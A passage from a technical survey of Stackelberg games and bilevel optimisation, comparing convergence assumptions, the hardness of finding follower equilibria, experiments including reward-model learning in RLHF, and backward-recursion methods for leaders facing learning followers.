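| Zeng and colleagues, fixed τ | finite, PL condition on a mixed objective, invertible Hessian | 1/ε³ samples | Φ_τ |
| Zeng and colleagues, vanishing τ | the same | 1/ε¹⁰ samples | Φ |
| Saxena and colleagues | PL condition on its own objective, locally smooth reply | 1/ε² samples | Φ_τ, up to approximation error |
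| Saxena and Aggarwal | constrained, reply need not be unique | 1/ε⁸ samples | the expected outcome under a given learning algorithm |

None of these theorems guarantees a global optimum, so a better rate only means that the leader reaches some stationary point sooner.

### PL conditions and the leader

If Φ_τ satisfied a PL condition with constant m, a squared gradient norm of ε would put the leader within ε/(2m) of its best value. The rates for Φ_τ would then be rates of convergence to a global optimum. Entropy regularisation doesn't guarantee this condition. In the commitment game at τ = 0.1, the gradient is zero at p = 0.682, where the leader earns 1.53 less than its best value, so no positive m satisfies the condition.

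Saxena and colleagues list removing a PL assumption on the "outer-level objective" among their advances over Gaur and colleagues. Despite that name, the assumption concerns the follower's parameters. For each fixed leader choice, the follower's value plus σ times the leader's value must satisfy a PL condition in the follower's policy. (Gaur and colleagues' paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) The condition makes the penalised problem easy to solve for the follower's policy and gives the penalised objective a gradient. It doesn't restrict how Φ varies with the leader's choice, so it doesn't rule out bad stationary points in the leader's problem, and dropping it gives up no global guarantee. Saxena and colleagues describe the assumption accurately later in their paper, and still assume a PL condition for the follower's own objective.

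Gaur and colleagues do not verify their condition, but Zeng and colleagues assume a similar one and sketch how to derive it in the finite case. Their derivation requires that the starting distribution cover every state, that the penalty be heavy enough, and that every policy that occurs in training give each action at least some minimum probability. The PL constant shrinks with the square of that minimum. In the commitment game with p = 1 and τ = 0.1, the follower's optimal smoothed policy plays Right with probability 0.000045, whose square is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

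In *Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization*, Quan Xiao and Tianyi Chen aim for global optima. Their example with a follower that copies the leader showed that PL conditions on the two original objectives are not enough. They therefore place the condition on the penalised objective, which combines both levels. Their joint condition treats the leader's and follower's variables as one block, so every stationary pair maximises the penalised objective. Their blockwise condition treats the two sets separately, and it yields a global optimum only if the leader's inequality holds after the follower's variables have been optimised. If the inequality held only for a fixed reply, it would not rule out the trap in the coordination game, where the leader's payoff is linear in p for each reply.

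Xiao and Chen verify their conditions for particular models in representation learning and in data hyper-cleaning, which reweights noisy training examples. Neither involves a follower that solves a Markov decision process. The conditions also fail for large penalty weights in a game where Φ has a strict local maximum below the global one, because the penalised objective then has a similar local maximum. The conditions can therefore be used to show that a game has no traps, but not to remove existing ones.

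### Experiments

Shen and colleagues tested their method on ten random Stackelberg Markov games with 100 states and five actions per player. With either penalty, the leader earned more than when both players followed their own partial gradients, and the follower's shortfall fell to about zero. The comparison shows that accounting for the follower's reply helps, but not how close the leader came to the optimum, because it doesn't include the optimal value of each game.

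Zeng and colleagues could compute Φ exactly in a 10 × 10 grid, where the leader places a goal and the follower learns to reach it. A decaying temperature gave better results than either of two fixed ones, and partial gradients did not reach the optimum. In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets, but they set the entropy bonus to zero, so the experiment didn't test the decaying temperature. Kudo and colleagues report that the method of Thoma and colleagues often did worse or became trapped in local optima when the regularisation was weak or the leader had many parameters. They attribute this to errors in the method's gradient estimates.

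The most detailed results come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. The leader is a reward model that learns to predict which of two recorded behaviours a judge prefers, and the follower is an agent trained on that model's rewards. Yang and colleagues compared four such methods on six games and simulated robots, with 3,000 pairs of behaviours each and five random seeds. The last column shows an agent trained on the true reward.

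| Task | Yang and colleagues | Thoma and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Alternating training | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 | 7,504 | 6,798 | 6,125 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 728 | 651 | 562 | 891 |
| SpaceInvaders | 596 | 602 | 554 | 484 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 | 3,976 | 4,023 | 3,467 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 | 2,488 | 2,258 | 2,389 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,812 | 2,803 | 2,799 | 2,456 | 2,208 |

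Their method scored highest of the four on every task except SpaceInvaders, although some of its leads are much smaller than the spread between seeds. They describe its performance as on a par with training on the true reward, but it reached only 66% to 86% of that score on every task except Hopper.

These scores measure how well the follower plays, but the leader's objective is to predict preferences. On BeamRider, the reward model of Yang and colleagues predicted about 54% of preferences correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 85% for alternating training. They interpret the low accuracy as the hypergradient exploring for rewards that produce better policies. The low accuracy also means that the higher game scores are not evidence of a better solution to the leader's stated problem.

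## What changes when the followers also play against each other?

Most theorems about smoothed replies concern a single follower. Its best value is unique even when its best policy isn't, so a penalty method can measure how far a policy falls short of that value. Followers who affect one another have no common value to maximise. Their reply is an equilibrium, and different equilibria can give the same follower different payoffs. Φ therefore has a gradient only if the equilibrium is unique or a selection rule picks one that varies smoothly with the leader's policy.

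An entropy bonus no longer guarantees uniqueness. Take the two followers from the market-entry example, who each earn 1 if they choose the same standard, and give each a bonus with temperature τ. If one follower chooses A with probability b, the other's only best reply is to choose A with probability σ((2b − 1)/τ), where σ is the logistic function. The equilibria are the solutions of

b = σ((2b − 1)/τ).

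One solution is b = ½. The right-hand side has slope 1/(2τ) there, so if τ is below ½ there are two more solutions, one on each side. At τ = 0.1, these lie within 0.0001 of 0 and 1. The game between the followers then has three equilibria, even though each follower's reply to the other is unique and smooth.

### How hard is it to find the followers' equilibrium?

Fink's theorem guarantees that the followers have an equilibrium in stationary policies, so the only difficulty is finding one. Computer scientists measure this difficulty with PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is already PPAD-hard, and as Garrido-Merchán notes, a one-shot game is a Markov game with one state.

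*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that approximate stationary equilibria are hard to find even in Markov games with two players, a discount factor of ½ and only one player acting in each state. For some constant ε, it is PPAD-hard to find stationary policies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the condition has to hold only on average over the starting distribution, the paper proves hardness for errors proportional to 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Extending this to a constant error requires the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

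The proof starts from a network of gates that compute with numbers between 0 and 1. The network may contain loops, so one can't evaluate it gate by gate, and finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. Each gate becomes a handful of states with two actions each, and the probability of the second action represents a number in the network. Daskalakis and colleagues choose rewards and transitions so that a player gains by deviating whenever these probabilities violate a gate. The probabilities in an approximate equilibrium therefore approximately satisfy every gate.

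Equilibria among the followers remain hard to compute in Markov games even if the followers can coordinate through shared random signals, which make the problem tractable in one-shot games. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the signals recommend actions, and no player gains by ignoring them and following its own policy. When only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to coordinate, so these equilibria are no easier to find than Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-complete when a single player controls all the transitions, even with two actions per player. In those games, both players' actions can affect the rewards in the same state, so the signals could have helped.

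These results add a second difficulty for the leader, on top of the NP-hardness of finding the best commitment. The leader can compute a single follower's reply to any given policy in polynomial time. But when there are two followers, their game can be any two-player Markov game, since the leader's actions may have no effect on it. Finding their reply to even one leader policy is therefore PPAD-hard in the worst case.

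The problem becomes easy again if the followers can use shared signals and let their policies depend on the number of steps played. One can then compute an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium by working backwards from a distant final step. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such an equilibrium from about |S|³A/((1−γ)¹⁰ε³) episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. This bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players, but the factor 1/(1−γ)¹⁰ is already 10¹⁰ at γ = 0.9. A game can also have many such equilibria at every step, so the leader still needs a selection rule before it can differentiate Φ.

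### A first-order method for strongly monotone games

Papers that prove convergence for the leader usually avoid these hard cases by assumption. As before, F(x, y) lists the followers' gradients. The followers' game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and every leader choice x,

(F(x, y′) − F(x, y)) · (y′ − y) ≤ −μ‖y′ − y‖² for all y and y′.

The equilibrium is then unique. If y and y′ were both equilibria, no follower could gain to first order by moving from one to the other, so F(x, y) · (y′ − y) ≤ 0 and F(x, y′) · (y − y′) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities shows that the left-hand side above is at least zero, which is possible only if y = y′. The condition also makes the Jacobian F_y invertible, which the total gradient requires. The two followers in the three-firm market satisfy the condition with μ = 1.

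In *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025) use this assumption to look for an ε-stationary Stackelberg equilibrium, a pair (x, y) in which no follower can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy and the leader's gradient has length at most ε. They define this gradient with the followers' response fixed, which suggests the partial gradient, but their theorem is about the total gradient ∇Φ.

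Their algorithm avoids second derivatives. For a maximising leader, each round does the following:

1. It finds an approximate equilibrium z of the followers' game.
2. It finds the y that maximises V_L(x, y) − λ Σᵢ [Vᵢ(x, z) − Vᵢ(x, yᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]. This shifts each follower slightly in the leader's favour, while the penalty treats the other followers as fixed at z.
3. It moves the leader along ∇ₓV_L(x, y) + λ Σᵢ [∇ₓVᵢ(x, yᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − ∇ₓVᵢ(x, z)].
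4. It raises the penalty weight λ.

The stated bound for k followers is of order k²ε^(−6−α) gradient evaluations, for any positive α. The leader takes about 1/ε² steps, and step t uses roughly k²t² evaluations for the followers' equilibrium, which adds up to k²/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by at least 64.

The three-firm market shows that the leader's update is wrong when followers interact. There, the followers' equilibrium output is (1 − x)/3 each, and step 2 lowers it by x/(2λ). As λ grows, the direction in step 3 approaches

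(1 − 2x) − 2(1 − x)/3 + x = (1 − x)/3,

while the true total gradient is (1 − 2x)/3. The leader keeps expanding until x = 1, where its profit is zero. It makes the same mistake as the earlier leader that ignored how the two followers respond to each other. (The paper also requires each follower's payoff to be strongly concave in x and yᵢ together. Subtracting x² from both followers' profits achieves this without changing anyone's choice.)

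The missing part, −x/3, comes from how the other followers' equilibrium strategies respond to x. Niu and colleagues include terms for this response in one lemma but omit them from the algorithm's update. Restoring them would require the followers' sensitivities, which the method was designed to avoid.

*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, states that the earlier paper's method applies only when the Jacobian is block-diagonal, meaning that no follower's strategy affects another follower's gradient.

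Their first correction adds δ times the leader's payoff to every follower's payoff and lets the followers reach a new equilibrium. For small δ, the equilibrium shifts by about −δF_y⁻¹∇_yV_L. Multiplying this shift by F_xᵀ and dividing by δ gives the reply term of the total gradient, provided F_y is symmetric.

| Direction the leader follows | Formula in the three-firm market | Where the leader stops | Its profit there |
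|---|---|---|---|
| Partial gradient | (1 − 4x)/3 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Niu and colleagues, large λ | (1 − x)/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues | (1 − 2x)/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

When F_y isn't symmetric, the total gradient needs the inverse of F_yᵀ rather than of F_y. Suppose follower 1 copies the leader, follower 2 copies follower 1, and the leader earns y₂ − x²/2. Once both followers have responded, the leader earns Φ(x) = x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1. The method adds a small multiple of the leader's payoff to each follower's payoff. Only follower 2 shifts, because the leader's payoff doesn't depend on y₁. But follower 2 doesn't respond directly to x, so the method calculates that changing x has no effect on the leader's payoff through the followers. The leader then follows the remaining gradient, −x, and stops at x = 0, where it earns 0 instead of ½.

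Ho and colleagues fix this with an auxiliary game. Differentiating F(x, y) · (y − y*) with respect to y gives F + F_yᵀ(y − y*), which contains the transpose they need. They approximate this derivative with differences of first derivatives, subtract F and add δ∇_yV_L. The result is zero at about y* − δ(F_yᵀ)⁻¹∇_yV_L, which is the required shift. The auxiliary game is strongly monotone only near the original equilibrium, so the search has to start there and δ has to be small. The total computation is of order k²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε increases it only about fourfold.

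### Are policies in Markov games strongly monotone?

Strong monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for firms that choose quantities, but it fails in every finite one-shot game without a bonus, because payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. If only one follower changes its strategy, its own gradient stays the same, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero.

A large enough entropy bonus restores the condition, but it can change the game the leader faces. For the two followers choosing standards, the bonus contributes at least 4τ of downward curvature in each follower's probability, and the interaction between them contributes 2, so the game is strongly monotone exactly when τ is above ½. At those temperatures, the bonus makes the followers too random to coordinate, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose each standard with probability ½. The leader then does best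 to stay out of the market and earn 1, although it could earn 3 by entering if the followers coordinated on A.

Markov games add another obstacle, because values aren't concave in the policy even for one follower. In the two-move corridor, where the value is 0.9pq, moving from p = q = 0 to p = q = 1 raises both components of the gradient by 0.9, but the condition requires the combined change to be negative. An entropy bonus can't fully fix this, because at p = 0 the agent never reaches the middle cell. Changing q then affects neither its reward nor its bonus, so no positive μ works. A starting distribution that covers the middle cell would help, but the bonus would still have to outweigh the product pq.

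Strong monotonicity can fail even when the followers compete with each other. A strongly monotone game always satisfies the Minty condition, but that condition failed in a zero-sum Markov game with one state and two actions per player. The convergence theorems for strongly monotone followers are therefore of little use for followers that learn policies, unless the followers can be strongly regularised and still behave realistically.

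### Followers that may reach one of several equilibria

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, allow the followers to settle on an equilibrium at random. They show that neither the strong nor the weak convention is safe in that case. In their example, the leader has three strategies, and under each of them the followers reach one of three equilibria with equal probability. With the large payoff in their example set to 30 and the small one to 1, the leader earns:

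| Leader's strategy | The three possible payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 0, −30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 29, 29, −1 | 19 |

An optimist chooses strategy 1 for the chance to earn 30, and a pessimist chooses strategy 2 to avoid any loss. Both earn 0 on average, while strategy 3 earns 19. Raising the large payoff can make the loss arbitrarily large.

The leader can instead maximise the average by sampling an equilibrium and differentiating through it. Each follower's equilibrium strategy satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend "the gradient is zero" to strategies on the boundary by adding a multiplier for each constraint. Differentiating all the followers' conditions together gives one linear system for how the equilibrium changes with the leader's strategy. The resulting gradient is correct on average if the system's matrix is invertible and small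 changes in the leader's strategy don't change the probability of reaching the sampled equilibrium.

Suppose the followers in the market-entry game coordinate on A with probability w and on B otherwise. The leader enters with probability q, and its sampled gradient is 2 under A and −1 under B, so it averages 3w − 1. When w is fixed, this average is the exact slope of Φ(q) = 1 + (3w − 1)q.

The estimate goes wrong if w depends on the leader. Let w = 1 − q, so that more frequent entry drives the followers away from A. Then

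Φ(q) = 1 + 2q − 3q²,

which is largest at q = ⅓, where the leader earns 4/3. But the average sampled gradient is 2 − 3q, so the leader settles at q = ⅔ and earns 1, no more than by staying out. For continuous distributions of equilibria, Wang and colleagues capture such changes with an equilibrium flow, a velocity v that describes how the equilibria move as the leader's strategy changes. It satisfies ∂p/∂x = −∇·(pv), where p is the probability density of the equilibria, and it takes the place of the ordinary sensitivity in the gradient. In their algorithm they use the KKT sensitivity even when its conditions fail, on the hypothesis that it is a good approximation.

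The experiments covered subsidies for players of one-shot games, payments to defenders who patrol overlapping targets, and cyber insurance. The leader had a budget or participation constraint that depended on the followers' equilibrium. The gradient method earned the leader clearly more than general-purpose optimisers did, and kept violations of the budget small. In the subsidy problem, the leader set 3,000 subsidies, and the general-purpose optimisers did barely better than paying nothing.

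That setting includes an entropy bonus of weight 1. Wang and colleagues say this bonus makes the equilibrium unique because it makes each follower's payoff concave. But concavity in a follower's own strategy guarantees only that the follower has a unique best reply to the others' strategies. With the same bonus, two followers who each earn 3 for choosing the same standard still have three equilibria.

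A leader can also stay with one equilibrium as it learns. Ho and colleagues start each search for the followers' equilibrium from the previous one. They assume that the game is strongly monotone within a fixed distance of every local equilibrium and that the first guess is close enough to one of them. They prove that small leader steps then keep the algorithm on a single smooth branch of equilibria. Φ has a gradient along that branch, but the starting point determines which branch the algorithm follows. In the market-entry game, a leader on the A branch would end with 3 and one on the B branch with 1.

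They used this method to design auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, with neural networks representing both the auction and the bidding strategies. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the learned auction earned 0.404, compared with 0.417 for the best possible auction. The network started by imitating a first-price auction without a reserve price, which earns ⅓, so learning closed about 85% of the gap to the optimum. With unequal bidders, it earned 0.435 out of a possible 0.453. These are rare cases in which one can compare the leader's result with a known global optimum.

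### Followers that don't interact

The equilibrium problem disappears if no follower affects another, as in the side-payment problem of Wei and colleagues. Maximising the sum of the followers' values then maximises each follower's value, and the only remaining ambiguity is which policy a follower chooses when it has several optimal ones.

The leader can still have bad stationary points. In one example, the leader can pay x₁ to change the first follower's behaviour and x₂ to change the second's. The first follower switches at a payment of 1 and the second at 2. The leader earns 5 if only one switches and 6 if both do, minus what it pays.

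| Payments (x₁, x₂) | Leader's objective |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 3 |

All four are local maxima. A leader that starts by paying nothing stays there, because a small payment costs money without changing anyone's behaviour.

Their algorithm updates the payments and the followers' policies together, and at every step it weights the followers' shortfall so that the shortfall keeps moving towards zero. The convergence proof assumes that the followers' values satisfy a PL condition with the same constant for all policies. As the earlier three-action example showed, softmax policies don't satisfy this condition unless every action's probability stays above some minimum.

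In an experiment, two robots crossed a 6 × 6 grid, and the leader paid them to visit goals they would otherwise avoid. Every run started with payments of 2.

| Initial policies | Final payments | Leader's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Best replies to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Best for the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to visit its target, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

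In all three runs, the robots ended within 0.0003 of their best values. The worst result came from the most natural starting point, where the robots had already learned their best replies.

### Very many followers

When followers are numerous and alike, the leader can track the mean field instead of each follower separately. Zeng and colleagues, in their work on Stackelberg mean-field games, update three things at every step:

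- the leader's policy, by a policy gradient step that treats the current mean field as fixed;
- the policy of one representative follower, by a policy gradient step with an entropy bonus;
- the estimate μ of the mean field, by moving it a little towards the state that the representative follower has just visited.

Two critics estimate the values that the policy updates need. All the step sizes shrink as k^(−1/2) after k steps, but their constants differ so that the leader updates slowest, then the mean field, then the follower, and the critics fastest. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to solve the followers' game before each leader step.

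The theory rests on two main assumptions. The first, contraction, concerns the followers. When they all reply optimally to a mean field μ, their replies produce a new mean field. Contraction requires that any two different mean fields produce new ones that are closer together by a fixed factor. This guarantees a unique equilibrium, and contraction holds when the temperature τ is high enough. If a large population chooses between the two standards, and each member's reward is the share of others who make the same choice, contraction again requires τ above ½. The assumption excludes populations that could settle on either of two conventions. It also excludes some games with a unique equilibrium. If members instead prefer the less popular standard, the equilibrium is unique at every temperature, but contraction still requires τ above ½.

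The second assumption is gradient alignment, which keeps the leader's partial gradient g at an acute angle to ∇Φ. It requires constants η₁ and η₂ such that

η₁ ∇Φ · g ≥ ‖∇Φ‖² and η₂ ∇Φ · g ≥ ‖g‖².

The algorithm moves the leader along an estimate of g, and the first inequality ensures that this raises Φ. The theorem's statement omits this inequality, but the theorem can't hold without it, because the leader could then stop where g is zero but ∇Φ is not.

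Under these assumptions, the smallest expected value of ‖∇Φ‖² over the first k steps falls as k^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many samples. An earlier single-loop method for strongly convex inner problems has a rate of k^(−2/5), which requires about 316 times as many. The result is a stationary point of the game with the entropy bonus. Zeng and colleagues describe solving mean-field games without regularisation as an open problem, even when there is no leader.

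They tested the algorithm in three economic simulations, with 30 runs each:

- In a market-entry game, the leader steers a population between two options. The algorithm learned faster than the three alternatives and reached a better final reward.
- In a shop-positioning game, the leader opens a shop near an existing attraction. If customers don't mind crowds, it learns to open at the same spot, and if they care only about avoiding crowds, it spreads its choice evenly. The leader learned faster than with the alternatives, though the followers learned somewhat more slowly.
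- In a pricing game, the leader uses penalties or bonuses to steer firms towards a target level of inventory. The algorithm beat the other mean-field methods, but the leader earned slightly less than with a method that trains neural networks for the leader and followers simultaneously. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their assumption of a normally distributed mean field may explain the gap.

### Alignment and bad local maxima

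Gradient alignment guarantees that the leader moves uphill, but it doesn't determine which local maximum the leader approaches. The coordination game with an exact follower satisfies this condition with η₁ = η₂ = 1 everywhere except at the kink, where the leader chooses A with probability p = ⅓. But a leader that starts below the kink gets stuck at B.

The kink isn't to blame. Replace the follower with a large population whose members ignore one another and receive an entropy bonus, and let the leader's payoff include the same bonus. The population's reply then maximises the leader's payoff as well, so a small change in the reply has no first-order effect on the leader, and the two gradients agree everywhere. Contraction also holds, because no member responds to the mean field. The reduced objective is smooth:

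Φ_τ(p) = τ log(exp(2p/τ) + exp((1 − p)/τ)).

At τ = 0.1, the leader's payoff falls until p reaches about 0.31 and then rises. So a leader that starts below 0.31 moves towards B and a payoff of about 1, even though its partial gradient equals its total gradient at every step.

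## Which methods seek the global equilibrium directly?

A leader stuck at B in the coordination game would notice its mistake if it also calculated what it could earn when the follower plays A. Some methods make such comparisons instead of relying on a vanishing gradient. They require stronger assumptions than gradient ascent, such as exact knowledge of the payoffs or followers that ignore the future.

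### One linear program per reply

For one-shot games with one follower, Conitzer and Sandholm's method, described earlier, makes this comparison exactly. Let r_L(a,b) and r_F(a,b) be the players' payoffs when the leader plays a and the follower plays b. For each reply b, the leader finds the probabilities x(a) that

maximise Σ_a x(a) r_L(a,b) subject to Σ_a x(a) [r_F(a,b) − r_F(a,b′)] ≥ 0 for every b′.

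The constraints make b a best reply. They allow ties, so the method uses the strong convention. In the coordination game, the program for A gives p = 1, with value 2, and the program for B gives p = 0, with value 1. The method compares these solutions and rejects p = 0, the bad local maximum, because its value is lower.

The programs can be merged, as Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show. Let z(a,b) be the probability that the leader plays a and recommends b to the follower. The merged program is

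maximise Σ z(a,b) r_L(a,b) subject to Σ_a z(a,b) [r_F(a,b) − r_F(a,b′)] ≥ 0 for every b and b′.

For each b, rescaling the numbers z(a,b) to add up to one gives a feasible solution of the separate program for b. The merged objective is therefore a weighted average of payoffs that the separate programs can reach, so its maximum is the highest payoff that any of them can reach. This is why signals never help the leader in a one-shot game with one follower. If the merged program also required that the leader have no reason to deviate, its feasible solutions would be the correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. Dropping that requirement cannot lower the maximum, so the leader earns at least as much by committing as in any correlated equilibrium.

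### Learning the payoffs from samples

The linear programs need exact payoffs. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the leader has only noisy samples. It proves that for any algorithm and any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player in which the leader loses at least ½ with probability at least ⅓.

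The proof uses two games that are almost identical. In the first, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower's first reply | Follower's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1, (1 + δ)/2 | 0, (1 − δ)/2 |
| Safe | ½, 1 | ½, 1 |

The second game swaps the follower's two payoffs in the risky row. The leader should play Risky in the first game and Safe in the second, and either mistake lowers its payoff by ½. Telling the games apart takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, so for any fixed number of samples, the algorithm can't reliably choose the right action when δ is small enough. Mixing doesn't help, because the follower's preference still depends only on the sign of a tiny difference.

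Bai and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker target. Let W_ε(a) be the leader's worst payoff over all replies that bring the follower within ε of its best payoff. The unavoidable loss is

gap_ε = max_a W₀(a) − max_a W_ε(a).

Their algorithm samples every pair of actions equally often. For each leader action, it keeps all replies that look nearly optimal for the follower, then picks the leader action with the best worst case over those replies. With A leader actions and B follower actions, about AB/ε² samples bring the leader within gap_ε + ε of its best value, and no algorithm can do this with substantially fewer. In the example, the cautious leader plays Safe whenever ε exceeds δ, which loses ½ in the first game and nothing in the second.

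The gap is at most ε in zero-sum games, where two replies that are nearly equal for the follower are nearly equal for the leader too. It can also be small when the leader can mix. In the commitment game, the leader can move away from the tie at p = ½ until Right is better for the follower by more than ε, which lowers the leader's payoff by only ε/2. This calculation, like that of Bai and colleagues, counts only deterministic replies. If the follower can mix in some Left, the leader loses 2√ε, as calculated earlier. For ε = 0.01, these losses are 0.005 and 0.2.

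Planning for the worst case also makes the computation harder. With mixed commitments and the strong convention, linear programs still solve the estimated game in polynomial time. For the worst case over nearly optimal replies, Bai and colleagues give only a method that goes through the 2^B subsets of the follower's B actions. They also study a game in which the leader picks one of A actions and the follower then faces a Markov decision process with S states and H steps. The number of episodes needed to learn this game grows as H⁵S²AB/ε². With ten states and ten steps, the factor H⁵S² alone is ten million.

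The near-tie problem does not arise when the follower's reply is smooth. In the risky row, a softmax follower with temperature τ plays the first reply with probability σ(δ/τ) in the first game and σ(−δ/τ) in the second. The leader earns close to ½ from Risky in both, so a wrong choice lowers its payoff by only about δ/(4τ). *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) studies followers that randomise in this way and estimates their responses from observed behaviour by maximum likelihood, first for myopic followers and then for far-sighted ones.

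### Working backwards with myopic followers

Zhong and colleagues turn the backward method for myopic followers into a learning algorithm for episodes of H steps. It assumes that the leader knows all the rewards but not the transition rule, and that the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Before each episode, the algorithm goes backwards through the steps and does the following:

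1. It estimates the leader's future value for each state and joint action by regression on past transitions.
2. It adds a bonus where data are scarce, which encourages exploration.
3. It solves a one-shot game in each state. The leader's payoffs are its immediate reward plus the estimated future value, and the followers' payoffs are their immediate rewards.

Regret, the total amount by which the leader falls short of its equilibrium value over all K episodes, is at most of order H²√(d³K), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall therefore drops below ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. This regret bound guarantees global optimality and is only a factor of √(dH) above the known lower bound.

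A second version learns from recorded episodes. It subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, so the leader avoids actions it knows little about. With K recorded episodes, the shortfall is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K if the data cover the states and actions that the equilibrium visits, even if they don't cover the rest of the game.

These bounds are consistent with the near-tie result. A myopic follower's reply depends only on the leader's policy and the immediate rewards. The algorithm is given both exactly, so errors in the estimated transitions can't change the follower's preferences. If the rewards also had to be learned, near-ties would matter again.

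With one follower, step 3 is a set of linear programs. With several followers, it is NP-hard in general. Zhong and colleagues assume access to an oracle that solves it, so their bounds apply to the number of samples and not to computing time.

The method also covers far-sighted followers when only the leader's actions affect the next state. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a government that sets prices for companies. A company can't influence future prices, so it does best by maximising its reward at each step.

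### Why far-sighted followers break the recursion

In the earlier stop-or-continue game, a leader that works backwards chooses to keep in the second state, so the follower stops in the first and the leader gets nothing. Even committing to always share would have earned the leader 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The recursion fixes the leader's choice in the second state before accounting for how it affects the first.

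In zero-sum games, the recursion works even with far-sighted followers. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that one backward step multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most the discount factor γ. Value iteration, which repeats this step, therefore converges to the unique equilibrium value. With γ = 0.9, 66 steps reduce the error at least a thousandfold. The proof doesn't extend to general-sum games, because a tiny change in the follower's values can change its best response and make the leader's value jump.

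Even when the recursion converges in a general-sum game, the result may be poor. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) derives the fixed point explicitly and concludes that it need not give a reasonable leader policy unless it is known to be an equilibrium. The paper instead targets a policy whose value can't rise in one state without falling in another. In the stop-or-continue game, keeping half the time is worth 2.25 from the first state and 2.5 from the second, while always keeping is worth 0 and 3, so both policies meet this standard. The paper's algorithm never lowers the leader's value in any state, but the proof that it reaches the target covers only leaders that are themselves myopic.

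### Stackelberg Q-value iteration

*Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) bounds the error of a similar recursion after k steps. Each player has a table of values Q(s,a,b). In each state, the follower sees the leader's action and picks the reply with the highest value in its own table, and the leader picks its best action given those replies. The recursion then updates both tables with the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the actions chosen in the next state.

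Jeong and Lee acknowledge that this process can cycle in general. Their bound assumes that every choice is unique and imposes a relaxed policy condition. At the chosen actions, the leader's value may fall by at most ε if the follower switches, and the follower's value may fall by at most ε if the leader switches. For rewards between −1 and 1, the leader's table Q_k then satisfies

‖Q_k − Q*‖ ≤ 6γ^k/(1−γ) + 3ε/(1−γ),

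where Q* is the fixed point and the left-hand side is the largest error in any entry.

The second term doesn't shrink with more steps. The error can never exceed 2/(1−γ), so in the long run the bound is informative only if ε is below ⅔. Such a small ε means that each player's choice is close to the worst one for the other, as in a zero-sum game. In the coordination game, with payoffs halved to fit the range, the leader's payoff falls by 1 if the follower switches away from A, so ε must be at least 1. Jeong and Lee prove only that the condition holds for ε = 2/(1−γ), which is far too large to be useful.

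The experiment has a single state and γ = 0.8. At the solution, the follower would lose 0.5 if the leader switched, so ε must be at least 0.5. The error bound therefore can't fall below 7.5, even though no value in the game can exceed 5. The actual errors shrank geometrically, much faster than the theorem guarantees.

Convergence to Q* also doesn't guarantee a good commitment. Jeong and Lee state that the choices at the fixed point form a Stackelberg equilibrium, which they define as a leader policy that is optimal given the follower's reply to the whole policy. The stop-or-continue game is a counterexample to this claim, because at the fixed point the leader keeps and gets nothing.

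### Alternating best replies

He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, prove that a stationary equilibrium exists and is unique for one far-sighted follower. They assume that

- each player has exactly one best reply to every policy of the other;
- when the other player's policy changes by some amount, the leader's best reply changes by at most d_L times as much, and the follower's by at most d_F times as much;
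- the product d_L d_F is below 1.

The algorithm alternates between the two players' best replies. One full round multiplies the distance between any two leader policies by at most d_L d_F, so if this product is below 1, the leader's policies converge to a single limit by the Banach fixed-point theorem. If the product is ½, eight rounds are enough to reduce the error to a constant multiple of ε = 0.01.

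However, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. He and colleagues define the leader's policy as optimal against the follower's equilibrium policy, which stays fixed even if the leader commits to a different policy. The leader's step in the algorithm also holds the follower's policy fixed.

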